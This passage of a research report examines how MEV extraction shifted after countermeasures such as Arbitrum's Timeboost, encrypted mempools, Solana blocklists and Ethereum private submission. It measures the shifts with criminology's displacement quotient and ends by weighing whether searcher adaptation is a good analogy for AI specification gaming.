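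Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues found that under resale the same two firms remained dominant and their estimated arbitrage profits stayed about the same, while Arbitrum received less. They consider this most consistent with weaker competition through a shared intermediary, though they saw no evidence of an explicit agreement. If resale had made the market more efficient by giving each opportunity to the searcher who valued it most, more searchers should have become active and total profits should have risen. The firms' payments to Kairos are private, so outsiders don't know whether the firms or Kairos kept the money that Arbitrum lost.

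Reselling did not reduce failures. In rounds that Kairos won, 40.8% of express-lane transactions failed, compared with 32.1% for Wintermute. In one block, four of the six transactions Kairos sent failed. All six worked when Messias and Ferreira Torres replayed each one alone at the top of the block, so Kairos had apparently tested them separately without checking whether one would make another fail. The senders of the four failed transactions paid Kairos nothing and lost only the network fee. Under the probing model, this would encourage more attempts.

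The switch to Kairos resembles Yudkowsky's account in its timing. Wintermute and Selini competed in the auction for about ten months, then changed their behavior when a new option appeared. They kept the same trade but no longer had to outbid each other for the same head start. Contracts that had received transactions only in rounds won by one of the two firms began to receive them in rounds won by Kairos, so here we can be fairly confident that the same actors made the change. But Arbitrum had not forbidden anything, and the workaround reduced the DAO's revenue instead of harming traders as a sandwich attack would.

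## Commit-reveal and encrypted transactions, 2017–2026

A rollup's hidden queue protects traders only if the sequencer doesn't exploit what it reads. Cryptography could hide trades from everyone, including whoever orders them. In a commit-reveal scheme, users commit to a hidden transaction and reveal it after its place in the order is set. With threshold encryption, a committee decrypts the transaction instead of the user revealing it. Few chains have tried either method, so most claims about how searchers would respond are predictions.

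### Commit, wait, reveal

A basic commit-reveal scheme has four steps:

1. Alice writes a transaction and adds a long random number. She computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the two together, and publishes only the hash.
2. A block producer puts the hash in a block, which fixes its place in the order.
3. Alice publishes the transaction and the random number. Anyone can recompute the hash to check that she has changed nothing.
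4. The transaction executes in the place she reserved.

Without the random number, a searcher could hash every likely trade and look for a match.

Observers who see only a hash still learn that somebody is about to use a particular smart contract. In 2017, Lorenz Breidenbach, Philip Daian, Ari Juels and Florian Tramèr proposed submarine commitments, which conceal that too. The user sends ETH to a new address computed from the hidden transaction's details. Observers can't tell this from a normal payment until the user reveals the details, which lets the contract collect the money.

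The weak point of any such scheme is the third step, because Alice can decline to reveal. That gives her a free option to wait and see what happens before deciding whether to trade.

A searcher can use the option not to reveal its trades to attack trades it can't read, as Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach (2025) explain in *On the limits of encrypted mempools*. It guesses that a hidden transaction is a large purchase and places its own hidden trades around it. If the guess is right, the searcher reveals its trades. Otherwise it withholds them and loses nothing.

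The obvious remedy is a penalty for not revealing. Suppose that the guess is right with probability p, a successful attack earns G, and silence costs F. The attack pays on average if pG > (1 − p)F, so the penalty has to be at least

pG / (1 − p).

If searchers guess right 20% of the time and earn $400 when they do, a $100 penalty is enough to cancel their expected profit. If they earn $40,000, the penalty has to be $10,000. Garimidi and colleagues point out that the penalty has to be the same for every hidden transaction, since nobody can tell which ones are valuable. Every user would therefore have to lock up enough money to protect the largest trades, and honest users would lose it if their connection failed before they could reveal their transaction.

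The option is also valuable to arbitrageurs. In an example from Benedikt and Julian's *Hybrid Encrypted Mempools*, a pool sells ETH for 4,500 USDC. An arbitrageur commits to a separate trade for each price the outside market might reach, in steps of 10 USDC from 4,400 to 4,590. Just before the deadline, it reveals only the trades that have become profitable. This harms no particular trader, but the unused commitments take up space that other transactions could have used.

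### Giving the key to a committee

Threshold encryption prevents senders from backing out once their transactions are in a block, because a committee decrypts everything in it. The committee's n members jointly hold a decryption key, and any t of them can use it together. With n = 100 and t = 67, for example, 66 dishonest members couldn't read a transaction by themselves. Users encrypt their transactions to the committee, a block producer orders them without being able to read them, and the committee decrypts them once the order is final.

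In the simplest version, the committee publishes one key per round, which also exposes transactions that didn't get into the block. Decrypting only the included ones is safer but takes more work.

Garimidi and colleagues argue that trusting a committee of validators to decrypt transactions adds a risk beyond the usual assumption that most validators are honest, because validators who try to rewrite the chain do so in public, while committee members who decrypt early leave no evidence and can't be punished. The committee can also fail if too many members go offline, since nobody can then decrypt the transactions.

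Benedikt and Julian propose a hybrid to solve the second problem. The user encrypts the transaction with their own key, puts a hash of the key on the chain, and sends an encrypted copy of the key to the committee. Normally the committee decrypts the transaction, but if it's offline, the user can publish the key instead. A dishonest user regains the free option only when the committee is offline, and changing the committee's members often would make outages hard to predict.

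In the hybrid, however, the committee starts decrypting before the block is final, so trades in a block that the network later discards would become public. Sandwich bots already exploit private trades from Ethereum's discarded blocks.

Other designs replace the committee with secure hardware, or with a puzzle that takes a known time to solve. Users have to trust the hardware too, and the puzzle's solving time is hard to control precisely.

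### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides a transaction's contents, but a searcher can still learn a good deal from what surrounds them. Garimidi and colleagues describe four main clues:

| Visible clue | What it may reveal | Cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the encrypted message | The type of transaction | Padding wastes bandwidth and block space |
| Time of sending | A regular seller, or a reaction to news | Delays make trading slower |
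| Network address | Who sent it, and so their past habits | Anonymity networks have problems of their own |
| Paying account, fee and gas limit | The sender, or which exchange they are using | Spammers could send transactions that can't pay |

The last is the hardest to hide. Users could attach a cryptographic proof that they are able to pay, but this would add a lot of computation. Builders also need to see fees to choose the most valuable transactions.

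Such clues can be enough, as the attacks on three very regular traders on Base suggest.

### How much a trade's size gives away

A system might also reveal part of the trade. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, calculate when a partial leak makes a sandwich attack certain to be profitable. In their model, the searcher knows which tokens the victim is trading, the direction of the trade, and its slippage limit, but knows only a range for its size. The searcher can buy the places directly before and after the victim's trade, but has to choose the size of its front-run with only this information. It uses only front-runs that let the victim's swap go through at every size in the range. The pool charges no fee and keeps the product of its holdings constant.

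Under these assumptions, only the bottom of the range matters. A given front-run worsens the price of a small trade by a larger percentage than that of a big one, so if the smallest possible trade stays within its slippage limit, all the larger ones do too. The smallest trade also yields the least profit. If the pool holds X of the token that the victim pays in, the slippage limit is τ, and the smallest possible trade is ℓ, then the searcher is sure to make at least

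τℓ(X + ℓ) / (X + τℓ)

before costs. The attack is certain to pay when this is more than its cost c. If c is small compared with the pool, the value of ℓ at which that happens is roughly c / τ.

The pool in the first worked example held 2,000,000 USDC. With a 1% slippage limit and an attack that costs 100 USDC, the exact threshold is 9,951 USDC:

| What leaks about the trade's size (USDC) | Lowest profit after costs (USDC) |
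|---|---|
| Between 5,000 and 50,000 | −50 |
| Between 20,000 and 50,000 | 102 |
| Exactly 40,000 | 308 |

The last row shows the earlier sandwich with a 1% limit, which earned 408 USDC before costs. A 0.5% limit would raise the threshold to about 19,800 USDC, so more could be leaked safely.

However, staying below the threshold only prevents a guaranteed profit. In this pool, a front-run of 10,076 USDC lets the victim's swap go through whatever its size. If the trade turns out to be 40,000 USDC, that front-run earns 404 USDC before costs, almost as much as if the attacker had known the size. If more than a quarter of hidden trades were that large, attacking all of them would be profitable on average, even if the rest earned nothing. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can remain possible even when the size is fully hidden.

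Hiding the direction helps much more. Buying ETH first raises its price, which hurts a victim who is buying but helps one who is selling, so no single trade can front-run both. A well-designed encrypted mempool would hide the direction, and probably the tokens and slippage limit too. The model is therefore more relevant to services that disclose some details on purpose, such as the order-flow auctions.

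### Getting the contents early, or late

A searcher could pay for the contents of an encrypted transaction instead of guessing them. Committee members could leak them, and so could a wallet provider that encrypts transactions for its users. Garimidi and colleagues also expect builders to buy decryption keys from users, who rarely know how much their trades are worth to a searcher and may accept too little. Builders could pressure users to sell by putting readable transactions at the top of the block and encrypted ones at the bottom. By the standard of similarity used so far, a sandwich based on a purchased key is about as close to the original as possible.

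A block producer might also trick the system into decrypting a trade without executing it. zkSecurity's *Encrypted Mempools*, by a firm that audits such systems, describes several ways this could happen:

- The producer fills a block with expensive transactions and puts the target at the end. The committee decrypts the target, but the block has no room left to run it, so the producer can front-run it in a later block.
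- An account's transactions have to run in numerical order. The producer includes number 8 before number 7, so number 8 is decrypted and fails. It becomes valid again after number 7 runs, and by then its contents are public.
- An attacker copies someone's encrypted message into a transaction of its own. The copy may be useless as a trade, but decrypting it reveals the original.

These are design errors that developers can fix. zkSecurity recommends tying each encrypted message to its sender and treating every decrypted transaction as finished, whether it succeeds or fails.

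No method of hiding trades before they execute prevents backrunning, because each trade still changes the pool's price in public. Lin and colleagues show that arbitrage after a trade of size q can earn up to q² / (X + q) if the outside price still equals the pool's price before the trade. For the 40,000 USDC order, that maximum is the same 784 USDC as in the first worked example. Because searchers can't see the trade in time to follow it directly, Garimidi and colleagues expect some to send transactions speculatively, as searchers already do on rollups with hidden queues.

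### Shielding a manipulator

Encryption also hides trades from people who would have limited the damage. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (Marsh, 2026) analyzes this problem for perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. To keep its price near the asset's, the contract requires traders on one side to regularly pay those on the other. This funding payment depends on the gap between the two prices over some period.

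Suppose an attacker holds a large position on the receiving side and makes a trade that widens the measured gap. In a public mempool, arbitrageurs can see the pending trade and place a correcting trade right behind it. If the mempool is encrypted, they can't read the trade until its batch has closed, so their correction has to wait for the next batch. Faster decryption wouldn't help, because the delay comes from closing the batch before anyone can read it.

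In Marsh's model, the distortion shrinks at a rate ρ once correction starts, and the funding payment depends on the average distortion over a period W. If encryption delays all correction by δ, it multiplies that average by

(ρδ + 1 − e^(−ρ(W − δ))) / (1 − e^(−ρW)).

With ρW = 8 and a delay of a tenth of the period, the factor is 1.8. The attack's value grows with the square of this factor, so it rises about 3.2-fold. The inputs are invented, and Marsh doesn't present them as estimates for any real exchange. The comparison also assumes that correction in a public mempool starts immediately.

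Encryption can also make manipulation harder, because the attacker no longer sees other people's trades. With these numbers, encryption helps the attacker on balance if they keep more than about 56% of their ability to aim the attack. A sandwich attacker would lose nearly all of that ability, but this manipulator wrote the trade that matters most and so already knows it.

Marsh proposes leaving time for correction after the reveal before measuring the gap. Positions opened in the hidden batch also would not receive the next payment. Without this second rule, an attacker could secretly enlarge a position just before getting paid, and competitors who might have bid up the price of entry couldn't see the opportunity.

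This exploit would be very different from a sandwich attack, and Marsh reports no real case of it. It would also differ from displacement as Yudkowsky describes it, because the patch would make an existing exploit more profitable, and the people using that exploit might never have run a sandwich bot.

### What has been measured

The best-known working system is Shutter, on the Ethereum-compatible network Gnosis Chain. According to Gnosis Chain, a user connects their wallet to an endpoint that encrypts each transaction. Participating validators put the encrypted transactions in a block, and a committee of "Keypers" then decrypts them by combining shares of the key.

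Gnosis Chain's *Welcome to the Future* describes a public explorer that shows how long encrypted transactions take to be included, how many Keypers are active, and how many validators take part. It also mentions a service that resends stuck transactions. The explorer's figures would show whether the system works and how quickly, but not whether it reduces extraction. Measuring that would require the number of encrypted trades and the rates of attack on them and on similar unencrypted trades. There appears to be no published study with these numbers, or even a reliable count of Shutter's users.

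Newer systems don't fill the gap yet. Aptos Labs, which develops the Aptos blockchain, commissioned an audit of its encrypted mempool in March 2026 (zkSecurity, *aptos encrypted mempool*, 2026), but an audit looks for faults in code and can't show how traders will behave. *Threshold Encrypted Mempools with mev-commit Preconfirmations* presents a version of Shutter's encryption for Ethereum that needs no change to the protocol. Builders promise to include transactions before seeing their contents and lose money if they break the promise.

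The predicted workarounds can't count as evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, because researchers found them by asking what a profit-seeking searcher would do next, which assumes the claim instead of testing it. The predictions can still help designers close some of the gaps before anyone exploits them. Designers learned about the gaps in most of the earlier countermeasures from attackers.

### Ethereum's two proposals

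Two proposals would build encrypted transactions into Ethereum itself. In December 2025, Luhn proposed an encrypted mempool in *EIP-8105*, in which anyone can act as a key provider, using a committee, secure hardware or another method. In February 2026, Elowsson, Ma and Florentine proposed a rival, LUCID, in *Hegota Headliner*. LUCID became EIP-8184 in March, and by then the EIP-8105 team fully supported it as a main feature of Hegotá, an upgrade planned for 2027.

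LUCID encrypts each transaction and lets the sender keep the key. The sender buys a ticket to reserve a place, and publishes the encrypted transaction. Once the block is fixed, the sender or a chosen delegate releases the key. The next block must start with all the transactions revealed in time.

The case for building this into Ethereum goes beyond preventing sandwich attacks. Elowsson and colleagues want to extend another proposal, FOCIL, which lets groups of validators force pending transactions into the next block to prevent censorship. FOCIL can't safely force through a trade that anyone could front-run while it waits in public. *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, the case for EIP-8105, argues that visible transactions have driven most users out of the public mempool and aims to let everyone take part in it on equal terms again. Benedikt and Julian add that private services have left some users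 unprotected, citing a dashboard that showed a sandwich attack about every 30 seconds.

The last argument has weakened, since attacks in the public mempool have fallen sharply as traders moved to private services. But users of those services still have to trust the companies that run them, and an encrypted public mempool could remove that need.

The main objection is that LUCID brings back the free option. *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* argues that LUCID is really a commit-reveal scheme. An attacker who places k hidden transactions ahead of a victim can choose which to reveal from 2ᵏ combinations, so ten hidden transactions give 1,024 choices. LUCID charges for transactions that stay hidden and lets users limit how many others can precede theirs, but these measures make the attack more expensive without preventing it. To deter attackers, a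 user may also have to pay a high fee for a place at the top and briefly lock up 128 times the fee.

Builders could gain an option too. A committee of validators votes on which keys arrived in time. If 45% vote yes, 45% vote no and the other 10% send conflicting votes, the next builder can decide whether to include the transaction. LUCID is also hard to use safely, because a user who pays from a known account gives attackers a good idea of what the trade will be. Still, the critic takes no firm position against LUCID, which may be the best available design until threshold encryption improves.

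EIP-8105 has a similar weakness because its key providers can withhold a key after seeing the block. A commenter in *Universal Enshrined Encrypted Mempool EIP* warned that providers could do this whenever a trade had become unprofitable. To limit the damage, the proposal allows one encrypted transaction to follow another only if both use the same provider or the later one's provider trusts the earlier one's. Another commenter, in *Encrypt The Mempool!*, thinks this rule would push small providers to trust the largest one and so entrench it.

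Users would also lose some benefits. *SoK: Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens* (Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) objects that current designs would suppress the auctions that pay users for the right to backrun their trades in the same block. Passerat-Palmbach works at Flashbots, which runs one of those auctions, but the objection follows from the design, because searchers can't bid on a trade they can't read. Elowsson's answer is that senders could attach their own backruns, according to the summary of a March 2026 meeting in *Encrypt The Mempool #2* (2026). Professional traders could do this themselves, but most users would need a wallet to do it for them.

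LUCID did not make it into Hegotá. *h is for hardness*, a note on what the upgrade should contain, rejected it as a main feature because it "hasn't matured enough yet". Developers chose FOCIL instead, according to *Hegotá*, Ethereum's page on the upgrade. The November 18, 2026 version of *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of changes as considered, proposed or declined, and neither encrypted mempool is among them.

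LUCID depends on FOCIL, according to its entry in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the register of proposed changes. LUCID's prospects therefore worsened on December 3, when developers agreed to drop FOCIL from Hegotá and concentrate on defenses against quantum computers. They still have to ratify the decision. This account comes from Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-generated report based on a single news article.

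The upgrade does keep frame transactions, which let accounts set their own rules for approving a payment. Thiery's *Encrypted frame transactions* sketches a way to add LUCID's encryption to them and execute hidden trades in the same slot. Users could still hold their own keys, so the design would again have to deal with people who choose not to reveal them.

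## How much extraction was displaced, and by what

Nobody has measured how searchers respond to encryption, but there is enough evidence to compare most of the other countermeasures. The table rates the causal evidence as strong if researchers followed the same operators across the change or had a comparison group. Moderate means the new behavior came soon after the patch and the patch is a good explanation for it. Weak means timing is almost the only evidence.

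| Patch | Blocked act | What rose | Same actors? | Similar harm? | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots' private auction, 2021 | Public bidding wars | Private bids for the same trades | Unknown | Yes, for traders | Moderate |
| Batch auctions on CoW Swap, 2021 | Profit from order within a batch | Gaming of solver rewards | Unlikely | No | Weak |
| CoW's ban on pennying, 2022 | Subsidized bids | Overbidding | Unknown | Yes, for honest solvers | Moderate |
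| Private submission on Ethereum, from 2022 | Public sandwiches | Licensed backruns, some private sandwiches | Unknown | Only from the private sandwiches | Weak |
| Relay fix, 2023 | Taking bundles apart | A variant that its finders reported | Yes | No known losses | Weak |
| Closing Jito's mempool, March 2024 | Sandwiches based on its stream | Private mempools, failed transactions | Unknown | Yes, from the private mempools | Moderate |
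| Solana Foundation's removals, June 2024 | Subsidies for attacking validators | Rival private mempools | Partly different | Yes | Weak |
| Marinade's blocklist, February 2025 | Stake for attacking validators | Replacement validators, cross-block sandwiches | Probably, for validators | Yes | Moderate for validators, weak for bots |
| JitoSOL's delistings, October 2025 | Stake for attacking validators | Nothing measured | – | – | Weak |
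| Hidden queues on rollups | Sandwiches | Speculative probes | Unknown | No, a burden on the network | Weak |
| Arrival-order rule on Tron | Paying to go first | Races for speed | Unknown | Yes | Weak |
| Timeboost on Arbitrum, April 2025 | Races for speed | Resale of the head start | Yes | No, lower auction revenue | Strong for the switch to resale |
| Minimum fees on Base, from December 2025 | Bulk probing | Better-targeted arbitrage | Mostly surviving bots | No, less waste | Moderate |
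| Encrypted transactions | Reading pending trades | Not measured | – | – | None |

We know that the same people adopted the new method in only two of these cases. The brothers behind the relay exploit reported their second method, and the trading firms on Arbitrum switched to a reseller although nobody had blocked their old method. We therefore have the weakest evidence about who adopted the new method in the cases where traders lost the most.

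### What took the place of the blocked act

Traders kept suffering the same harm by a new route after six of the countermeasures, namely Flashbots' auction, private submission, Tron's ordering rule, and the first three measures on Solana. The bots that Heimbach and colleagues identified grossed about $385 million from trades that were supposed to have some protection, and 99.5% of this was on Solana, so an estimate of displaced harm mostly reflects Solana.

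A different harm followed in three cases, but only Jito's looks much like displacement. After Jito closed its mempool, bots that could no longer read pending trades had a reason to send more speculative transactions, many of which failed. CoW's solvers would have had just as much reason to game their rewards even if batching had blocked nothing. Arbitrum's auction lost revenue because its main bidders found a cheaper way to get the same head start.

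Two patches each led to a substitute that the designers accepted. Order-flow auctions gave searchers an approved way to backrun trades, and Base's minimum fees favored bots that waste less block space. Both substitutes are less harmful than what they replaced, though nobody has shown that former sandwich attackers switched to the approved backruns.

There is no sign that anyone used a replacement after the relay fix or JitoSOL's delistings. Batching on CoW Swap and hidden queues on rollups did not lead to a similar attack on a comparable scale either. Gogol and colleagues consider sandwiching "largely absent" from rollups with private mempools, but it was never established there, so there may have been nothing to displace. Heimbach and colleagues caution that their counts measure current attacks, and an unused opening could still become profitable.

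The growth of CEX-DEX arbitrage and of probing on rollups belongs in a separate group, because other causes explain both better than the measures against sandwiching do. Counting CEX-DEX arbitrage as displaced sandwiching would add more than $200 million to the total, based only on timing.

### The displacement quotient

Criminologists have a similar problem when burglaries fall in a neighborhood with extra patrols but rise next door. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a measure for this, the weighted displacement quotient. It uses the number of crimes in the target area (A), a nearby area where the crime might go (B), and a control area that the measure should not affect (C). With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after, the formula is

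WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

Dividing by C adjusts for changes that affect every area, such as a citywide fall in crime. If the measure works, the bottom of the fraction is negative, so a rise in crime next door makes the quotient negative. A quotient of −0.4 means the rise nearby was 40% as large as the fall in the target area, and a quotient below −1 means the rise was larger than the fall. A positive quotient means that crime fell in both places, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

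In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, Cahill (2011) applied the formula to the redevelopment of housing projects in Milwaukee and Washington, DC, looking for displaced crime in rings 1,000 and 2,000 feet from each site. The Washington results pointed to a diffusion of benefits, while the Milwaukee results were mixed. Cahill stresses that the quotient is only descriptive. Bowers and Johnson designed it to show whether displacement might be present, not to measure its absolute size.

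On Solana, types of attack can stand in for areas. Let A be tight sandwiches and B be cross-block ones, meaning wide sandwiches that span several blocks. Between the period that began in June 2024 and the one that began in February 2025, tight sandwiches fell by about 34,000 a day and cross-block ones rose by about 13,600. Without a control, C stays constant and drops out, so the quotient is

13,600 / −34,000 = −0.40.

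The rise in cross-block attacks matched about 40% of the fall in tight ones. The total still fell by about 20,000 attacks a day.

By contrast, after JitoSOL's delistings in October 2025, tight attacks fell by about 4,500 a day and cross-block attacks by roughly 800 to 1,300, depending on how the averages are rounded. That puts the quotient between +0.2 and +0.3, which would count as a mild diffusion of benefits. The quotient can't be interpreted for the two earlier countermeasures, because the average number of tight attacks rose after both.

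### How far to trust the 40%

Trading volume is the largest gap in this calculation. If people traded less after February 2025, both kinds of attack would have had fewer possible victims. The table uses the volume of trading as C and shows how the quotient would change under different assumptions:

| Trading after February 2025, compared with before | Quotient |
|---|---|
| 25% higher | −0.27 |
| Unchanged | −0.40 |
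| 25% lower | −0.63 |
| 50% lower | −1.17 |

In the last row, the average trade would have been slightly more likely to suffer an attack after the blocklist than before it. Solana's trading was near record levels in December 2024, so a later decline is plausible, and 40% may well be too low. Heimbach and colleagues sampled all swaps in 80,896 slots to estimate each trading app's share, and a similar sample might provide the missing trading volumes.

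Even with those volumes, there would be no real control group. That would require a chain with the same memecoin boom and no new measures against sandwich attacks. Public attacks on Ethereum fell over the same months, but traders there were moving to private channels, which are also a countermeasure. The other chains in the study had too few attacks for a useful comparison.

The quotient also gives every attack equal weight, regardless of what it earned. A typical sandwich on Solana earned $3.22 before fees, while the average was nearly $14, so a minority of large attacks brought in much of the money. If cross-block attacks earned half as much on average as tight ones, they would have replaced only 20% of the lost profit. The published comparison of periods includes the number of attacks but not their value.

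Detection errors could bias the figure in either direction. Some supposed cross-block attacks are probably ordinary trades by people who bought a token and sold it quickly. If half of the supposed attacks in both periods were ordinary trades, the figure would again be 20%.

Some attackers disguise their trades by selling from a second wallet. Heimbach and colleagues can catch this if the first purchase and the transfer between wallets are in one transaction, but they could miss an attacker who moved the tokens less directly or waited longer to sell. Attacks split between wallets or transactions became much more common around the time Jito closed its mempool.

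Finally, the blocklist may not have caused the change at all. Users' protections improved during the same period, and the quotient measures only what rose and fell, so even a perfect measurement couldn't separate their effect from the blocklist's.

### Private and public attacks on Ethereum in dollars

The amounts on Ethereum can be roughly compared. The seven bots that specialized in private trades grossed $622,358 over three years, and attacks on trades exposed by discarded blocks grossed at least another $280,000. Public attacks cost victims tens of millions of dollars a year, but pricing errors make the exact figure uncertain.

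In March 2026, EigenPhi reported $4.75 million in profits for sandwich bots over the previous 30 days. According to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, $4.70 million of this reported profit came from three attacks that had actually earned almost nothing. In the largest, EigenPhi had valued a bot's leftover tokens at about $5 billion each.

The same three attacks accounted for about 78% of victims' reported losses. Without them, the 30-day total falls from about $6 million to $1.3 million, or from about $73 million to $16 million a year.

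These losses are not directly comparable with the private bots' $622,358, which is a profit. After the correction, public bots kept only about $50,000 in those 30 days because they had spent $1.4 million on fees, while their victims lost $1.3 million. Their profit therefore greatly understates the harm to victims.

Net profit can also be a misleading measure of how extraction changes over time. The largest private-trade bot of 2024 grossed $241,000 and paid 86% of it in fees. The largest since late 2025 grossed $218,000 and paid 37%, probably because Ethereum's fees had fallen. The second bot kept about four times as much while taking slightly less from the market.

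Profit before fees is a better proxy for victims' losses. Public bots made about $1.45 million before fees in the 30 days that EigenPhi covered. The specialists carried out 2,581 private attacks in March 2026, and would have grossed about $41,000 if each attack made $16, roughly the average for the bot then active. Public attacks therefore made roughly 35 times as much, although by then only about 5% of the trading volume on Ethereum's exchanges was still public. Victims lose more than attackers gain, partly because attackers also pay trading fees to the pool. In Mancino and Rezzoli's data, private victims lost $1.39 for every dollar of attackers' profit, a difference too small to change the comparison.

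Mancino and Rezzoli found 123,030 victims of public attacks in November and December 2024. If they lost an average of $131 each, as victims of private attacks in the same study did, public losses were then about $8 million a month. By March 2026, those losses would have fallen by more than $6 million a month, and private attacks would have replaced less than 1% of that drop.

The $131 average is unreliable because a few large losses raise it far above the $27 median. But even if the true fall was only a tenth as large, private attacks would have replaced less than 10% of it. So very little extraction probably moved into private sandwiches on Ethereum, though part of the fall may have been unrelated to private submission.

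The ratio of public to private attacks depends heavily on one bot. Public attacks outnumbered private ones by 58 to 1, but this bot made 55% of the public ones. Sandwiches made up only 29% of its swaps, just above the 25% minimum that Heimbach and colleagues set. With a 33% minimum, the bot would have been excluded and the ratio would have been about 25 to 1.

### What happened after crime prevention

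Research on crime offers a base rate for displacement. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding. Of the 574 checks for side effects in those evaluations, 26% found signs of displacement and 27% found signs that the benefits had spread. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the amount of displacement with the reduction in crime, and they suggested that displacement was only partial when it occurred.

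The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which presents these results for police, warns that the reviewers looked only for evidence "consistent with" displacement. It treats the percentages as a general guide to how often each outcome occurs. Later reviews of policing in high-crime areas also found that benefits spread to nearby places at least as often as crime moved there.

One reason is that some offenders give up. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another target after being prevented from committing a burglary. Others may overestimate how far a new measure reaches and avoid places it doesn't cover. Finding a target in an unfamiliar area also takes effort and is riskier.

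These rates may not apply well to MEV, because most of the crime research looked for the same offense in a nearby place, whereas attackers on Solana changed their method. Criminologists call this tactical displacement, and Guerette and Bowers found that most studies were poorly designed to detect it. Changes in timing and targets seem to be more common than changes in location. Offenders changed their timing in 36% of the checks for it and their targets in 33%, compared with 23% for location. But researchers may have checked for changes in timing and targets mainly where they expected to find them, which would inflate those percentages.

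In one study of tactical displacement, burglars broke in through the front of houses more often after a scheme restricted access to the backs. This shift took some time to appear, and burglary still fell substantially overall. After February 2025, attackers on Solana also made more use of the method that remained open, while the total fell. But changing a trading program is probably easier than learning to burgle a different kind of house, so displacement may be more common among searchers than the crime figures suggest.

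### Data that would identify the cause

A staggered rollout would provide much better evidence than comparing two periods. Suppose that a trading app randomly divides its users into two equal groups and protects only the first at the start. Attacks per 10,000 trades fall from 50 to 10 in the protected group and rise from 50 to 60 in the other. On a similar app with no new protection, they stay at 50. The quotient is then

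(60/50 − 50/50) / (10/50 − 50/50) = −0.25,

so attacks on unprotected users offset a quarter of the gain. Protecting the second group later would show whether the same thing happens again. Researchers would have to count both tight and wide attacks, or a change of method could look like a success.

Solana's stake pools already acted at different times, but comparing banned validators with the rest would not work as well because a banned validator could still supply trades for attacks in other validators' blocks, which would contaminate the control group. The comparison would also require the Solana Foundation to publish which operators it removed and when. Much of the current evidence about those removals comes from one developer's data, reported by Blockworks.

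Another option is to switch a measure on and off several times. If attacks fall each time it is on and rise each time it is off, a coincidental change in the market is unlikely to be the cause. This works better for a fee or an optional setting than for a ban, since few organizations would lift a ban and expose their users again for an experiment.

Tracking operators before and after a patch would show whether the old attackers adapted or newcomers replaced them. Heimbach and colleagues did this for two sandwich contracts on Base in 2026. All 21 accounts that sent front-runs through the second contract had previously used the first, and the two contracts shared a controller and were never active at the same time. This is good evidence that the same operator moved from the first contract to the second.

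Researchers could try something similar on Solana by following the money out of the wallets that made tight sandwiches before February 2025 and checking how many of the later cross-block attackers it reached. Shared funding from an exchange would prove little, because exchanges pay out to thousands of unrelated customers. A private wallet that funded both groups and hardly anyone else would be much stronger evidence.

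## How a market of searchers differs from a single optimizer

Even a complete record of what every searcher did after every patch would be evidence only about traders, so applying it to AI requires an analogy. Some people who work on MEV think the analogy is very close, and two of them argued this at a workshop on May 7, 2023. According to the program, Flashbots' *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol* (2023), Philip Daian, a co-author of *Flash Boys 2.0*, proposed using cryptocurrencies as an adversarial sandbox for testing assumptions about how agents behave. Sun goes further in *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices*, equating MEV with AI alignment and calling searchers "pretty good estimations of AI or AGI".

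Sun starts from commitments, promises that everyone knows a system will enforce, such as the terms of a smart contract. A blockchain can enforce them only once per block. Intelligent agents can react faster than that, so some contests will always end before any commitment applies. Sun calls the value taken in these contests MEV, and expects advanced AI to exploit the same lag in enforcement.

If this is right, designers will never close every gap. But Yudkowsky's claim is about where an optimizer goes when one gap closes, and Sun's slides don't cover what happened after any particular patch. They therefore don't show how closely MEV resembles specification gaming, in which an AI system meets its objective as written but in a way its designers didn't intend.

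### What the analogy has to preserve

A long list of similarities doesn't make an analogy good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same color as" obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one color often gather in groups, but we can't infer from this where to find congruent line segments.

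In an argument by analogy, the philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal connection between the features that two cases share and the feature we want to infer. The cases also must not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection. According to the encyclopedia, the causal condition is too strict in general, because good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. But it suits a claim about how optimizers respond to patches.

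When a countermeasure blocks a trade in the market, extraction moves elsewhere because the blocked trade was profitable for some reason, similar trades are profitable for the same reason, and somebody takes one of them up. A difference between searchers and an AI agent matters if it changes one of these three conditions.

An analogy can also support the modest conclusion that an idea is worth testing. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, and concluded that somebody should do the experiment. Researchers can experiment on AI systems too, so they don't have to rely only on evidence from the market.

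### New tactics without a search

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) showed that a market can appear to adapt even if nobody in it does. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. If the gas moves to another road, travelers stranded there can set off again, and the traffic shifts although nobody has changed route.

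The same could happen with bots. Suppose 90 bots make only tight sandwiches, 10 make only wide ones, and each makes ten attacks a day. A patch makes tight sandwiches unprofitable, so the owners of those 90 bots shut them down. With fewer rivals, each remaining bot finds 40 attacks a day. Tight sandwiches have fallen from 900 a day to zero and wide ones have risen from 100 to 400, which gives a displacement quotient of −0.33 even though nobody has changed a program. Solana's shift to cross-block attacks may have happened partly in this way.

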